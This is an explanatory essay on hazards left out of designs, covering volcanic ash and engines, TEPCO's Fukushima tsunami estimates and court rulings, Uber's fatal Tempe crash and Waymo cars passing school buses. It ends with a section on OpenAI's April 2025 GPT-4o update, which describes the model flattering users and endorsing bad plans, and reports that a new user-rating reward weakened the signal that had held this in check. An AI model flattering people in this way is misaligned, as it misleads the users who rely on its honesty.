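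Not every authority has moved that far. In a circular, Spain's air traffic service, ENAIRE (2025), still tells operators to avoid visible ash. ICAO puts the lower limit of visibility between 0.01 and 10 mg/m³, depending on the light and the angle, so the ash a pilot sees may be a harmless trace or five times the 2010 limit. The ATR crews had a similar difficulty with freezing drizzle.

Engine makers had no figure for ash tolerance in 2010, but now they must supply one. An EASA rule of March 2015 requires the manufacturer of a new or modified engine to establish the engine's susceptibility to ash, and no longer accepts advice to avoid visible ash as a substitute. However, Clarkson notes that the manufacturer has to test the engine only if it declares a tolerance between 4 and 1,000 mg/m³, so it can avoid the test by declaring less than 4. The benefit of knowing more was obvious during the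 2010 closure, but by 2016, with no closure on that scale since, Clarkson was already asking whether it would justify the cost.

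## The tsunami estimate at Fukushima Daiichi

In 2008, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) received an estimate that a tsunami at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant could be far higher than the plant could withstand. TEPCO asked an engineering society to study the matter and kept its reactors running. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the plant and cut off the power for cooling, and three of its six reactors melted down. In May 2026, more than 22,600 people were still evacuees, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

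### The design height and its revisions

The main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood 10 m above the local sea-level datum, and those of Units 5 and 6 stood at 13 m. The seawater cooling pumps stood at only 4 m. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains that TEPCO based its original design tsunami height on a single event. In 1960 an earthquake in Chile sent a tsunami across the Pacific, and the water at Onahama, a port 50 km south of the site, rose to 3.122 m. That figure went into the plant's permit in 1966 and was still the licensed design height in March 2011.

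In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) published a standard method for estimating tsunami heights at nuclear plants. An engineer selects the past tsunamis that affected a site most and models the fault behind each one, checking the model against the traces the water left. The engineer then varies the fault's position, depth and angle within reasonable limits and designs for the highest resulting wave. According to the JSCE, the electricity industry based its own design guidelines on this method in 2008. TEPCO ran 145 simulations. The highest wave, 5.7 m, came from a slightly enlarged version of a 1938 earthquake off Fukushima, and TEPCO raised its pumps to allow for a wave of that height. In 2009 newer seabed and tide data increased the estimate to 6.1 m.

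This procedure allowed a margin for the details of known earthquakes but hardly any for earthquakes in new locations. The Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under Japan, runs past Fukushima. Historical records showed no great earthquake on the stretch directly offshore, so the standard set of earthquake sources included none there.

### The 2002 assessment and the Jogan tsunami

Five months after the JSCE published its method, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, published a long-term assessment of the same coast. It concluded that an earthquake like the Meiji Sanriku earthquake of 1896 could strike anywhere along the trench from northern Japan to the Boso peninsula near Tokyo, including off Fukushima. It estimated the chance of such an earthquake somewhere along that stretch at about 20 percent in 30 years. The 1896 tsunami reached 38 m on the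 coast further north.

The other omitted source was the Jogan tsunami of 869, which geologists reconstructed from the sediment it left inland. In 2008 Satake and colleagues proposed that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.4 off Miyagi and Fukushima had caused it. The evidence was incomplete, and of five boreholes near TEPCO's two Fukushima plants, the two to the north contained tsunami deposits but the three to the south did not.

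TEPCO applied the JSCE method to both sources. In the spring of 2008, a subsidiary moved the fault model for the 1896 earthquake to the sea off Fukushima and calculated a maximum wave height of 15.707 m, at the south-eastern edge of the site. According to the Supreme Court of Japan's judgment *令和３年（受）第１２０５号 損害賠償請求事件* (2022), the calculated water depth around the Unit 4 reactor building was about 2.6 m, while the wave along the eastern front stayed below the 10 m ground level.

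The Jogan calculation gave a tsunami height of 8.7 to 9.2 m. A wave that high would not have reached the main buildings, but it would have put about 5 m of water over the ground where the seawater pumps stood. The design height accounted for neither the long-term assessment nor the Jogan tsunami. Both were omitted drivers in the strict sense, because the operator had calculated their effects.

### The decision to ask for more study

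In September 2006 the government revised its earthquake guidelines, and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), then the regulator, asked operators to check their existing plants against them. The guidelines covered tsunamis that were very rare but reasonable to expect during a plant's life. Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* (2026) uses testimony from later trials to reconstruct what followed. By the end of 2007, TEPCO's civil engineers had decided that the check had to include the long-term assessment. After the 15.7 m result, they began to look at breakwaters and a sea wall.

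On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the JSCE to study the assessment and to keep the existing design height until the study was finished. Makoto Takao, a civil engineering manager, testified that he "lost heart". His subordinate Toshimichi Kaneto expected the JSCE to confirm that a large tsunami was possible, because he knew of nothing that contradicted the assessment. Their colleague Toshiaki Sakai regarded the decision as "buying time". Kazuhiko Yamashita, a senior manager who had opposed designing for 15.7 m, told prosecutors that he had thought the figure unrealistic but had no particular scientific grounds for rejecting it.

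The JSCE's study then delayed the planning of any protection. In the summer of 2009 the civil engineers proposed a team from several departments. Sakai raised the proposal with the manager responsible for the earthquake resistance of equipment, who asked how he could take the problem to busy manufacturers when the water level was not settled. Sakai had to agree, because only the study could now settle it. TEPCO did not set up a working group on tsunami measures until August 2010.

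Asking for more study was not unreasonable, because the assessment did not include a wave model and TEPCO had used one from another part of the trench. But TEPCO added no interim protection during the study and set no condition under which it would shut down the reactors.

### What the regulator knew

NISA knew that TEPCO had revised its tsunami heights, but TEPCO never formally submitted the revised heights and NISA never reviewed them. Satake briefed NISA on the Jogan research in February 2009, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. At a regulatory panel meeting that June, the tsunami expert Yukinobu Okamura asked why nobody had addressed Jogan and called the omission unacceptable. By the end of 2010, NISA had received safety reports for Units 3, 4 and 5. None included a tsunami evaluation, which TEPCO planned to complete by 2016.

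Accounts differ on how much NISA could have done. The IAEA cites Japanese reports that the regulator had no authority to change a licensed plant's design basis. But according to the Supreme Court's judgment, the Electricity Business Act let the industry minister order an operator to repair, modify or temporarily stop a plant that did not meet technical standards. Those standards required protection against the tsunamis an operator had to expect, so the state could have acted if it had accepted the assessment.

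In early 2011 officials were drafting a new edition of the assessment, with a warning that huge tsunamis had struck the coasts of Miyagi and Fukushima several times. Okuyama reports that at a private meeting on 3 March, TEPCO asked them to change wording that could suggest Jogan-type earthquakes had recurred. By 8 March the draft included a statement that the data were insufficient to tell whether they had. TEPCO says it only wanted the text to reflect the current state of knowledge, but an operator with a stake in the answer should have made that argument in public. On 7 March TEPCO showed NISA its calculations, almost three years after receiving the 15.7 m figure. An official recalled that the meeting lasted 30 or 40 minutes.

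### The tsunami of 11 March 2011

Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake broke a section of the plate boundary about 450 km long and 200 km wide. The 2008 calculation had assumed a rupture of 200 km by 50 km.

| Year | Basis | Height at Fukushima Daiichi (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Chilean tsunami of 1960, as observed at Onahama | 3.1 |
| 2002 | JSCE method | 5.7 |
| 2008 | 1896 earthquake moved to the sea off Fukushima | 8.4 to 10.2 in front of the units, 15.7 at the southern edge |
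| 2008 | Jogan earthquake of 869 | 8.7 to 9.2 |
| 2009 | JSCE method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 |
| 2011 | Actual tsunami | 13.1, with flooding up to 15.5 |

The 2008 estimate of 15.7 m was very close to the actual flood height of 15.5 m, but the calculation had water coming over the south-eastern edge, whereas in 2011 it came over the whole seaward side and stood up to 5.5 m deep around the main buildings, about twice the predicted depth. The site had also sunk by about 0.66 m during the earthquake. TEPCO's later analysis found that waves from different parts of the rupture had arrived at Fukushima Daiichi at almost the same time and reinforced each other. This did not happen at its sister plant, Fukushima Daini, where the tsunami reached only 9.1 m.

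The earthquake had already cut grid power. The plant had several emergency generators, switchboards and battery systems, but most of these were in basements or on ground floors, so one flood disabled nearly all of them. Units 2 and 4 each had an air-cooled generator above ground, but these were useless because the switchboards they depended on were lower down and had flooded. Units 1, 2 and 4 lost all power at once, and Unit 3 ran on batteries for about 35 hours.

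### Whether the estimate was too uncertain to act on

TEPCO argued in December 2011 that its 2008 calculation had rested on hypothetical assumptions, because the JSCE method had no source off Fukushima and nobody had settled on a wave model for one. The IAEA records other reasons the company gave for taking no interim measures: history showed no great earthquake there, other utilities used the same method, and researchers needed more data on Jogan. No Japanese institution thought an earthquake above magnitude 9 was credible in the trench, and the government's Central Disaster Management Council had decided not to plan for a great earthquake off Fukushima. Experts were divided, and no one had predicted an earthquake as large as the one that occurred.

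The lack of historical earthquakes is the weakest of these reasons. The earliest tsunami in the records that the IAEA shows for this coast dates from 1611, about 400 years before the accident. By the formula for failure-free trials, 400 years without a great earthquake give a 95 percent upper limit of 0.75 percent on the annual probability, or one every 134 years. Nuclear engineers have to consider events that recur about once in 10,000 years, and a 400-year record provides almost no evidence about those. The appeal to the JSCE method is circular, since the dispute was about whether the method was right to leave out the sea off Fukushima. The appeal to magnitude 9 is also weak, because the plant could not have withstood even a much smaller event.

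In 2006, TEPCO's own engineers published a trial calculation that put the chance of a tsunami above 10 m at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. Okuyama reports that the graph shown to Muto in 2008 showed a frequency of about once in tens of thousands of years, and that by the end of 2010 an estimate for Unit 4 was only slightly below 1 in 10,000 a year. The engineers knew that water on the 10 m ground would almost certainly lead to core damage.

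The risk figures TEPCO had published for Units 1 to 4 left out both earthquakes and tsunamis, an example of completeness uncertainty. The published frequency of containment failure was 1.0 to 1.5 per 100 million years. Adding a tsunami risk of even 1 in a million per year makes the total at least 67 times the published figure, and adding a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year makes it several thousand times that figure.

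TEPCO says the method for calculating tsunami risk was still under development. That is fair, since the curves came from averaging experts' opinions, and an error of a factor of ten would not be surprising. But the later estimates were 10 to 100 times higher than 1 in a million a year, the level below which designers could usually ignore an event. Such uncertainty was a good reason to keep studying the risk, but it did not justify leaving the plant unprotected in the meantime.

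### A sea wall and cheaper protection

The company had options between building a wall and doing nothing. Okuyama lists steps that did not require agreement on a wave height: watertight doors and pipe openings, spare pump motors, batteries that staff could carry, and an independent power supply on high ground. He writes that similar measures at other plants cost between tens of millions and billions of yen, while major construction can cost tens of billions. The civil engineers mostly thought of walls and breakwaters, because watertight rooms and power supplies were the work of other departments.

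A rough calculation shows how much difference the cost makes. In 2022 a court put the damage from the accident at about 13 trillion yen. Suppose that the study would take three years, and that cheap protection would prevent nine in ten of the meltdowns that a large tsunami would otherwise cause. At a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected saving during the study is

1/100,000 × 3 × 13 trillion × 0.9 = about 350 million yen

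At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is about 3.5 billion yen, and at 1 in a million it is about 35 million. A sea wall takes years to build and would protect the plant for decades, so it is fairer to judge it by what it would save over 30 years. That is 35 billion yen at 1 in 10,000, roughly what a large wall costs, but only 3.5 billion at 1 in 100,000. On these figures, TEPCO could reasonably have waited for the study before committing to a wall, but not before installing watertight doors and spare batteries. The calculation also leaves out people's lives and homes, which strengthens the case for the wall as well as for the doors and batteries.

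Japan Atomic Power, which runs the Tokai Daini plant further south, faced much the same evidence. In 2007 the local prefecture published a tsunami scenario that gave a height of 5.72 m at the site, compared with 4.88 m by the JSCE method, and the company decided to build a 7 m wall around its emergency seawater pumps. In July 2008 its staff attended a meeting where Takao explained how the long-term assessment changed the estimate of tsunami risk. Between December 2008 and September 2009, the company fitted waterproof doors and other barriers to Tokai Daini's buildings for 33 million yen.

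The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 m at Tokai Daini, above the 2002 estimate but below the top of the wall, and the reactor shut down safely. The water never reached the buildings, so their waterproofing was not tested. The plant's operator was able to take partial precautions without waiting for experts to agree on a tsunami height, but the same measures might not have saved Fukushima Daiichi, where the tsunami was much higher.

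People disagree about whether waterproofing would have held back 5.5 m of water. In 2017 a district court in Maebashi found that raising the air intakes, or putting generators and switchgear on higher ground with permanent cables, would have prevented the accident. In January 2021 the Tokyo High Court overturned the ruling against the state, holding that neither a wall nor watertight buildings would have been enough (Jiji Press, *福島第1原発事故、国の責任否定 津波予見できず*, 2021). In its 2013 reform plan, TEPCO conceded that waterproof battery rooms or backup power might have prevented the worst of the accident.

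Power supplies on high ground are the strongest candidate for a precaution, because they work for any wave that does not reach them. During the accident, workers took batteries from their own cars and drove to hardware shops to buy more. An adequate supply did not reach the plant until the night of 14 March. A store of charged batteries and a rehearsed plan for connecting them would have been useful even if the 2008 calculation had been entirely wrong.

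### The inquiries

The parliamentary inquiry, NAIIC, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" in its final report and said that people could and should have foreseen it. In *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, the government's own Investigation Committee judged that both TEPCO and NISA had prepared insufficiently for tsunamis and severe accidents. The IAEA found that the JSCE method gave cautious heights when engineers included the source off Fukushima, which suggests that the choice of sources was a bigger fault than the wave calculations. International Business Times reported that the IAEA also criticised TEPCO for not acting on the warnings.

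### What the courts decided

In law, harm is foreseeable if people in the defendants' position could have expected it clearly enough to have a duty to prevent it. Claimants in negligence cases must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. TEPCO owes victims compensation without proof of either, because Japanese law holds nuclear operators liable regardless of fault. The disputes have therefore been mainly about the state and the company's former executives.

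On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled 3–1 that the state was not liable to evacuees. According to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, the high courts had found against the state in three of the four cases. The majority did not decide whether the tsunami was foreseeable, though it called the 15.7 m calculation reasonable. It ruled for the state because it concluded that, if the minister had ordered protection, TEPCO would probably have built a wall designed for the calculated wave, mainly on the south-eastern side, and the actual tsunami would still have come over the eastern side.

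The majority found no sign that any Japanese plant had relied on watertight buildings as its main protection against flooding. That may be correct, but it gives too little weight to their use as interim protection. Tokai Daini had waterproofed its buildings before the accident, and TEPCO itself had made buildings watertight at Fukushima Daini after the 2002 estimate.

In a separate opinion, Justice Hiroyuki Kanno considered what should have happened while a wall was being built. He thought no expert had yet shown that watertight buildings would work, and suggested that operators and regulators would have considered stopping the reactors temporarily or speeding up the work. He agreed that, with hindsight, both TEPCO and the state had moved far too slowly. Justice Koichi Kusano calculated that a tsunami of the size predicted in 2008 might not have caused a meltdown, partly because a weaker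 earthquake would have left the grid connection intact. His conclusion depended on several coincidences, such as Unit 4's fuel being out of the reactor that day, and he wrote that this made him shudder. Justice Mamoru Miura dissented and would have held the state liable.

Three former executives, Tsunehisa Katsumata, Ichiro Takekuro and Muto, stood trial for negligence over the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients after the evacuation. Takekuro told the court that "it is difficult to deal with issues that are uncertain and obscure," according to TRT World's *Japan court acquits ex-TEPCO bosses over Fukushima disaster*. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019 because it did not consider the tsunami predictable enough, and the High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court let the other two acquittals stand.

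Shareholders sued, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen for failing to prepare properly (Fortune, 2022). The Tokyo High Court reversed the order on 6 June 2025, holding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the court did not regard the long-term predictions as "pressing data" that required immediate safety measures. The shareholders said they would appeal.

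Later rulings on the state's liability have followed the 2022 judgment. The Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine evacuee cases on 22 January 2026, according to *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026). On 28 October 2026 the Tokyo District Court ordered TEPCO to pay 212 residents just over 63 million yen in total but rejected their claim against the state.

These judgments do not settle whether TEPCO made a good decision in 2008, because a court rightly wants much firmer evidence to convict people or order them to pay trillions of yen than a company needs to spend 33 million yen on doors. Nobody foresaw a magnitude 9 earthquake, just as nobody had predicted how ice would turn over the ATR at Roselawn. But TEPCO had good reason to think water could reach the 10 m ground and knew what would happen if it did.

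### Japan's rules since the accident

Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in 2012 and changed its reactor law the same year. Operators must now make existing reactors meet any new standards, and the NRA can order plants that don't comply to stop operating. The 2013 standards also require backup power and pumping equipment at least 100 m from the reactor building, and plants now use watertight barriers as well as sea walls. The NRA says it considers it important to update its rules with new safety findings. But it still has to judge when a new finding is strong enough to change the standards, and whether reactors may run while it decides.

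The NRA also depends on operators for much of its evidence. In September 2026 the president and chairperson of Chubu Electric Power announced their resignations after an outside panel found that the company had manipulated earthquake data for two reactors at its Hamaoka plant for years so that the figures met requirements. Chubu is withdrawing its applications to restart them (Yamaguchi 2026, *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data*).

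## Automated cars and the road situations left out of their design

TEPCO could argue that the tsunami it left out might not come for thousands of years. The ride-hailing company Uber could not say the same about people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The software in the self-driving cars it was testing on public roads in 2018 made no provision for them, and on 18 March one of the cars killed a woman who was crossing this way in Tempe, Arizona. In 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

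### The crash in Tempe

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. At 21:58 the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a dry, lit road when a 49-year-old woman walked across it, pushing a bicycle.

The NTSB's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the car's software classified the pedestrian and where it predicted she would go.

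| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
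| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for that kind of object. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally continue along it. But each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded that object's previous positions. The sensors tracked the woman for more than four seconds, but the software repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

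The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The system did not warn the operator during the delay. After it, the software could brake hard only if braking at up to 0.71 g would prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

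The delay was costly. When it began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 22 m from the point of impact. Police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of

19.3² / (2 × 9) = 20.7 m

This assumes that the brakes act instantly. With a 0.2-second lag, the car would still have hit her, but at about 14 mph.

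The Volvo also had its own emergency braking. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with this braking switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But in a British research centre's track test with a dummy, the car also either stopped in time or slowed down considerably.

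### How Uber came to leave out jaywalking

Uber knew that people jaywalk. It trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered them. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. At the crash site, bricks in the median formed what looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. Jaywalking was therefore, in the strict sense, a known cause of failure that the design left out.

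Uber most likely relied on the operator to avoid hitting jaywalkers. This is reasonable for a system in development, which will have gaps that a person has to cover. But it made the operator the main protection against a common hazard, and about five months before the crash Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. The remaining operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Uber had cameras that could have caught this, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

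The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems and miss more failures when failures are rare. The 50,000 trips may therefore have made the operators less watchful. The trips also tested the software and its operators together, so they provided little evidence of what the software would do alone.

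Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car. By then, its software could predict jaywalking and kept an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. In a simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber also phased out the one-second delay and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. The improved software may have made it possible to remove the delay, but Uber had largely solved the problem within nine months.

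### The operational design domain and ISO 21448

An automated car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developer has designed it to drive itself, such as certain roads, areas, speeds and weather. Software can enforce some of these limits. Uber's system, for example, would engage only on routes the company had mapped. Uber allowed testing at night but excluded highways, speeds above 45 mph, heavy rain and snow. It relied on operators to observe the weather limits.

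A developer can deal with a known hazard by defining the design domain to exclude the places, times or weather in which it occurs. Jaywalking is difficult to exclude because a pedestrian can step out on almost any street. To exclude it, Uber would have had to give up testing on most city streets, so in practice either the software or the operator had to handle jaywalkers.

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers harm that a car can cause when none of its parts has failed. It divides situations according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous. Developers are supposed to search for unknown hazardous situations, for example through simulation and road tests, and to reduce the risk from the known ones. If a known hazardous situation remains, they can improve the system, restrict its use, hand control to a driver or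 show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

In these terms, Uber relied on the driver to handle jaywalkers without making sure that the driver was watching. The standard does not forbid releasing a car with a known gap. It leaves developers to set and justify their own criterion for acceptable risk, so two companies could follow it and reach different decisions about the same gap. If the criterion is the average risk over all driving, a rare situation can be very dangerous and still hardly affect the result.

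Waymo's taxis have no human driver, so when the company learned that its cars were passing school buses, it had to fix the software, restrict the service or accept the risk.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo's software could recognise these buses and stop for them, but it also had a feature to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The two conflicted after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. In some encounters, the software calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on past the flashing lights. Waymo reported this in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

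Waymo's design therefore did account for school buses. Its software had one rule for stopping and another for making way, but testing before the release had not caught the conflict between them.

Waymo's first known case was on 22 September, a few days after most of the fleet had received the release. It happened in Atlanta, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. A local television station showed a Waymo car driving round a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month. On 30 October a company committee approved an urgent fix, which Waymo installed across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The recall filing mentions no restriction on driving near school buses in the meantime. Waymo counted 12 citations for passing school buses between 25 September and 14 November.

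In a letter of 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported a higher count of 19 cases since the start of the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road when the car drove past the bus. Five cases came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet. If so, Waymo's assurance was premature, but their cases don't show that the fix failed.

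On 2 December, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses and decided to issue a recall. The company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

### Violations after the fix

Austin recorded another violation by 1 December. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the city's total was 23 by late January 2026, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The recalled fault cannot have caused any Atlanta cases that happened before the August release.

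The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* gives Austin's rate up to 20 November as 1.5 violations a week. The next four violations occurred over about six or seven weeks of school, or roughly 0.6 a week. This supports Waymo's claim that the update helped, although four violations are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), adds that five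 other vehicles also passed the bus. Correcting the conflict between the two rules could not have prevented this violation, because the software had stopped the car correctly and a person overruled it. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber had relied on a person to correct the software.

The NTSB had opened its investigation on 23 January. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a separate inquiry on 9 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA did so because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The counts the two districts had given by January include only a few incidents after the fix, so NHTSA presumably knows of many more.

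Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it. Schools were also closed for part of that time. The inquiry should establish whether the cars still pass stopped buses.

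### The decision to keep operating

Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it solved the problem. On 24 November NHTSA asked the company whether it had complied or planned to. Waymo refused. Wilkins reports in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* that Austin's school police chief said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment".

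According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo said its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and that none of the incidents had led to a collision. It also said it was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers, who it said had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. In the recall filing, Waymo added that the sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working while a car passed a bus.

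Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the district's lawyer objected to Waymo "endangering our students while it attempts to implement a fix". The district believed Waymo had to show that its cars would obey the law before they drove among schoolchildren.

Waymo has responded to other faults by narrowing its cars' operational design domain until it had a fix. In 2026 it found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving when its cars were liable to enter closed construction zones on freeways, according to another NHTSA recall notice.

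Waymo had some reason to treat the school buses differently. When the district wrote on 20 November, every car already had the new software, whereas the flooding and construction faults had no remedy yet. But that reason doesn't apply to the weeks before 17 November, when the company knew the cause and some cars still lacked the fix. Each violation after that date also weakened it.

The restriction would have been expensive, since it covered more than eight hours of each school day, including both rush hours. A narrower one might have been enough. School buses follow fixed routes at regular times, so Waymo could have asked the district for its bus timetable and kept its cars off the bus routes when buses were due.

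### Average safety and the risk to children

As of December 2025, Waymo claimed that its cars had 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer with pedestrian injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operated. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that two independent analyses supported Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers.

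A good average can hide a serious risk to a small group. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 pedestrians a year, one of them a child at a school bus, and automated cars then replace all of those drivers. The other 99 injuries fall by 92 percent, to about 8, but injuries at school buses rise from one a year to ten. The total still falls from 100 to about 18.

The average still matters to those children, because they also cross other streets and ride in other cars. A child could be safer overall in the imaginary city, despite the greater danger at the bus. Suspending Waymo's service during school hours would also have put some of its passengers into cars with human drivers, who pass school buses too.

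But a city can have automated cars without allowing them everywhere. If the city in the example kept them away from school buses and nobody else passed the buses either, it would have about 8 injuries a year instead of 18. The good average is a reason to have automated cars, but not to leave a known fault uncorrected when an operating limit could keep most of the benefit. The risk also falls on children, who gain little from the taxi service and can't choose which cars pass their bus.

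Deciding whether the cars should have been near school buses requires knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers pass a stopped bus when they encounter one. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo would have about 54 in a 36-week school year, or roughly 0.5 percent of the 10,000 by human drivers. Its cars were better than human drivers only if they accounted for more than 0.5 percent of all encounters with stopped buses in Austin. That is doubtful for a company with about 3,000 cars nationwide, although a taxi spends much more time on the road than a private car. At the lower rate after the fix, about 0.2 percent would be enough, which makes Waymo's claim more plausible. The company could settle the question by publishing its number of encounters in Austin, but it told CBS News only that there were "thousands" a week across the country.

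The choice of comparison also matters for a crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child running across the street to her elementary school. She had minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison assumes the human driver would have started at the same speed. A more careful driver might have been going more slowly, and NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time.

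### What mileage can show

NHTSA reported that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding 2 million a week. These miles provide good evidence about common types of crash but little about the school bus fault. The cars drove the first 100 million miles before the August release that caused the fault, so those miles did not test that software. Crash statistics could not have revealed the fault later either, because none of the violations ended in a crash. Evidence of the fault came from cameras on the buses, a television station and Waymo's own monitoring.

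The absence of collisions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Austin and Atlanta had recorded 32 violations without a collision by late January. By the formula for failure-free trials, that record is compatible with a collision risk of up to 9 percent each time a car passes a stopped bus. The true risk is probably much lower, since the cars can still detect and brake for a child. But to show this way that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, Waymo's cars would have to pass about 3,000 stopped buses without hitting anyone, which no school district would allow.

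Waymo can much more safely measure how often its cars fail to stay stopped by staging encounters with a real school bus on a closed track. If 300 staged encounters produced no violation, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the violation rate would be 1 percent per encounter, for the buses and lights tested. In December 2025, Waymo met with Austin's school district to review data collection on different light patterns, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). By then, its cars had been passing the district's stopped buses for months.

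## The 2025 ChatGPT update that was not tested for sycophancy

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, without testing it specifically for sycophancy, a fault its staff had already discussed. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what pleases them, for example by flattering them, agreeing with their mistakes or endorsing their bad plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

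### How OpenAI trained the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, explains how the company updates its models. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, several reward signals score the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

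The April update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. It combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

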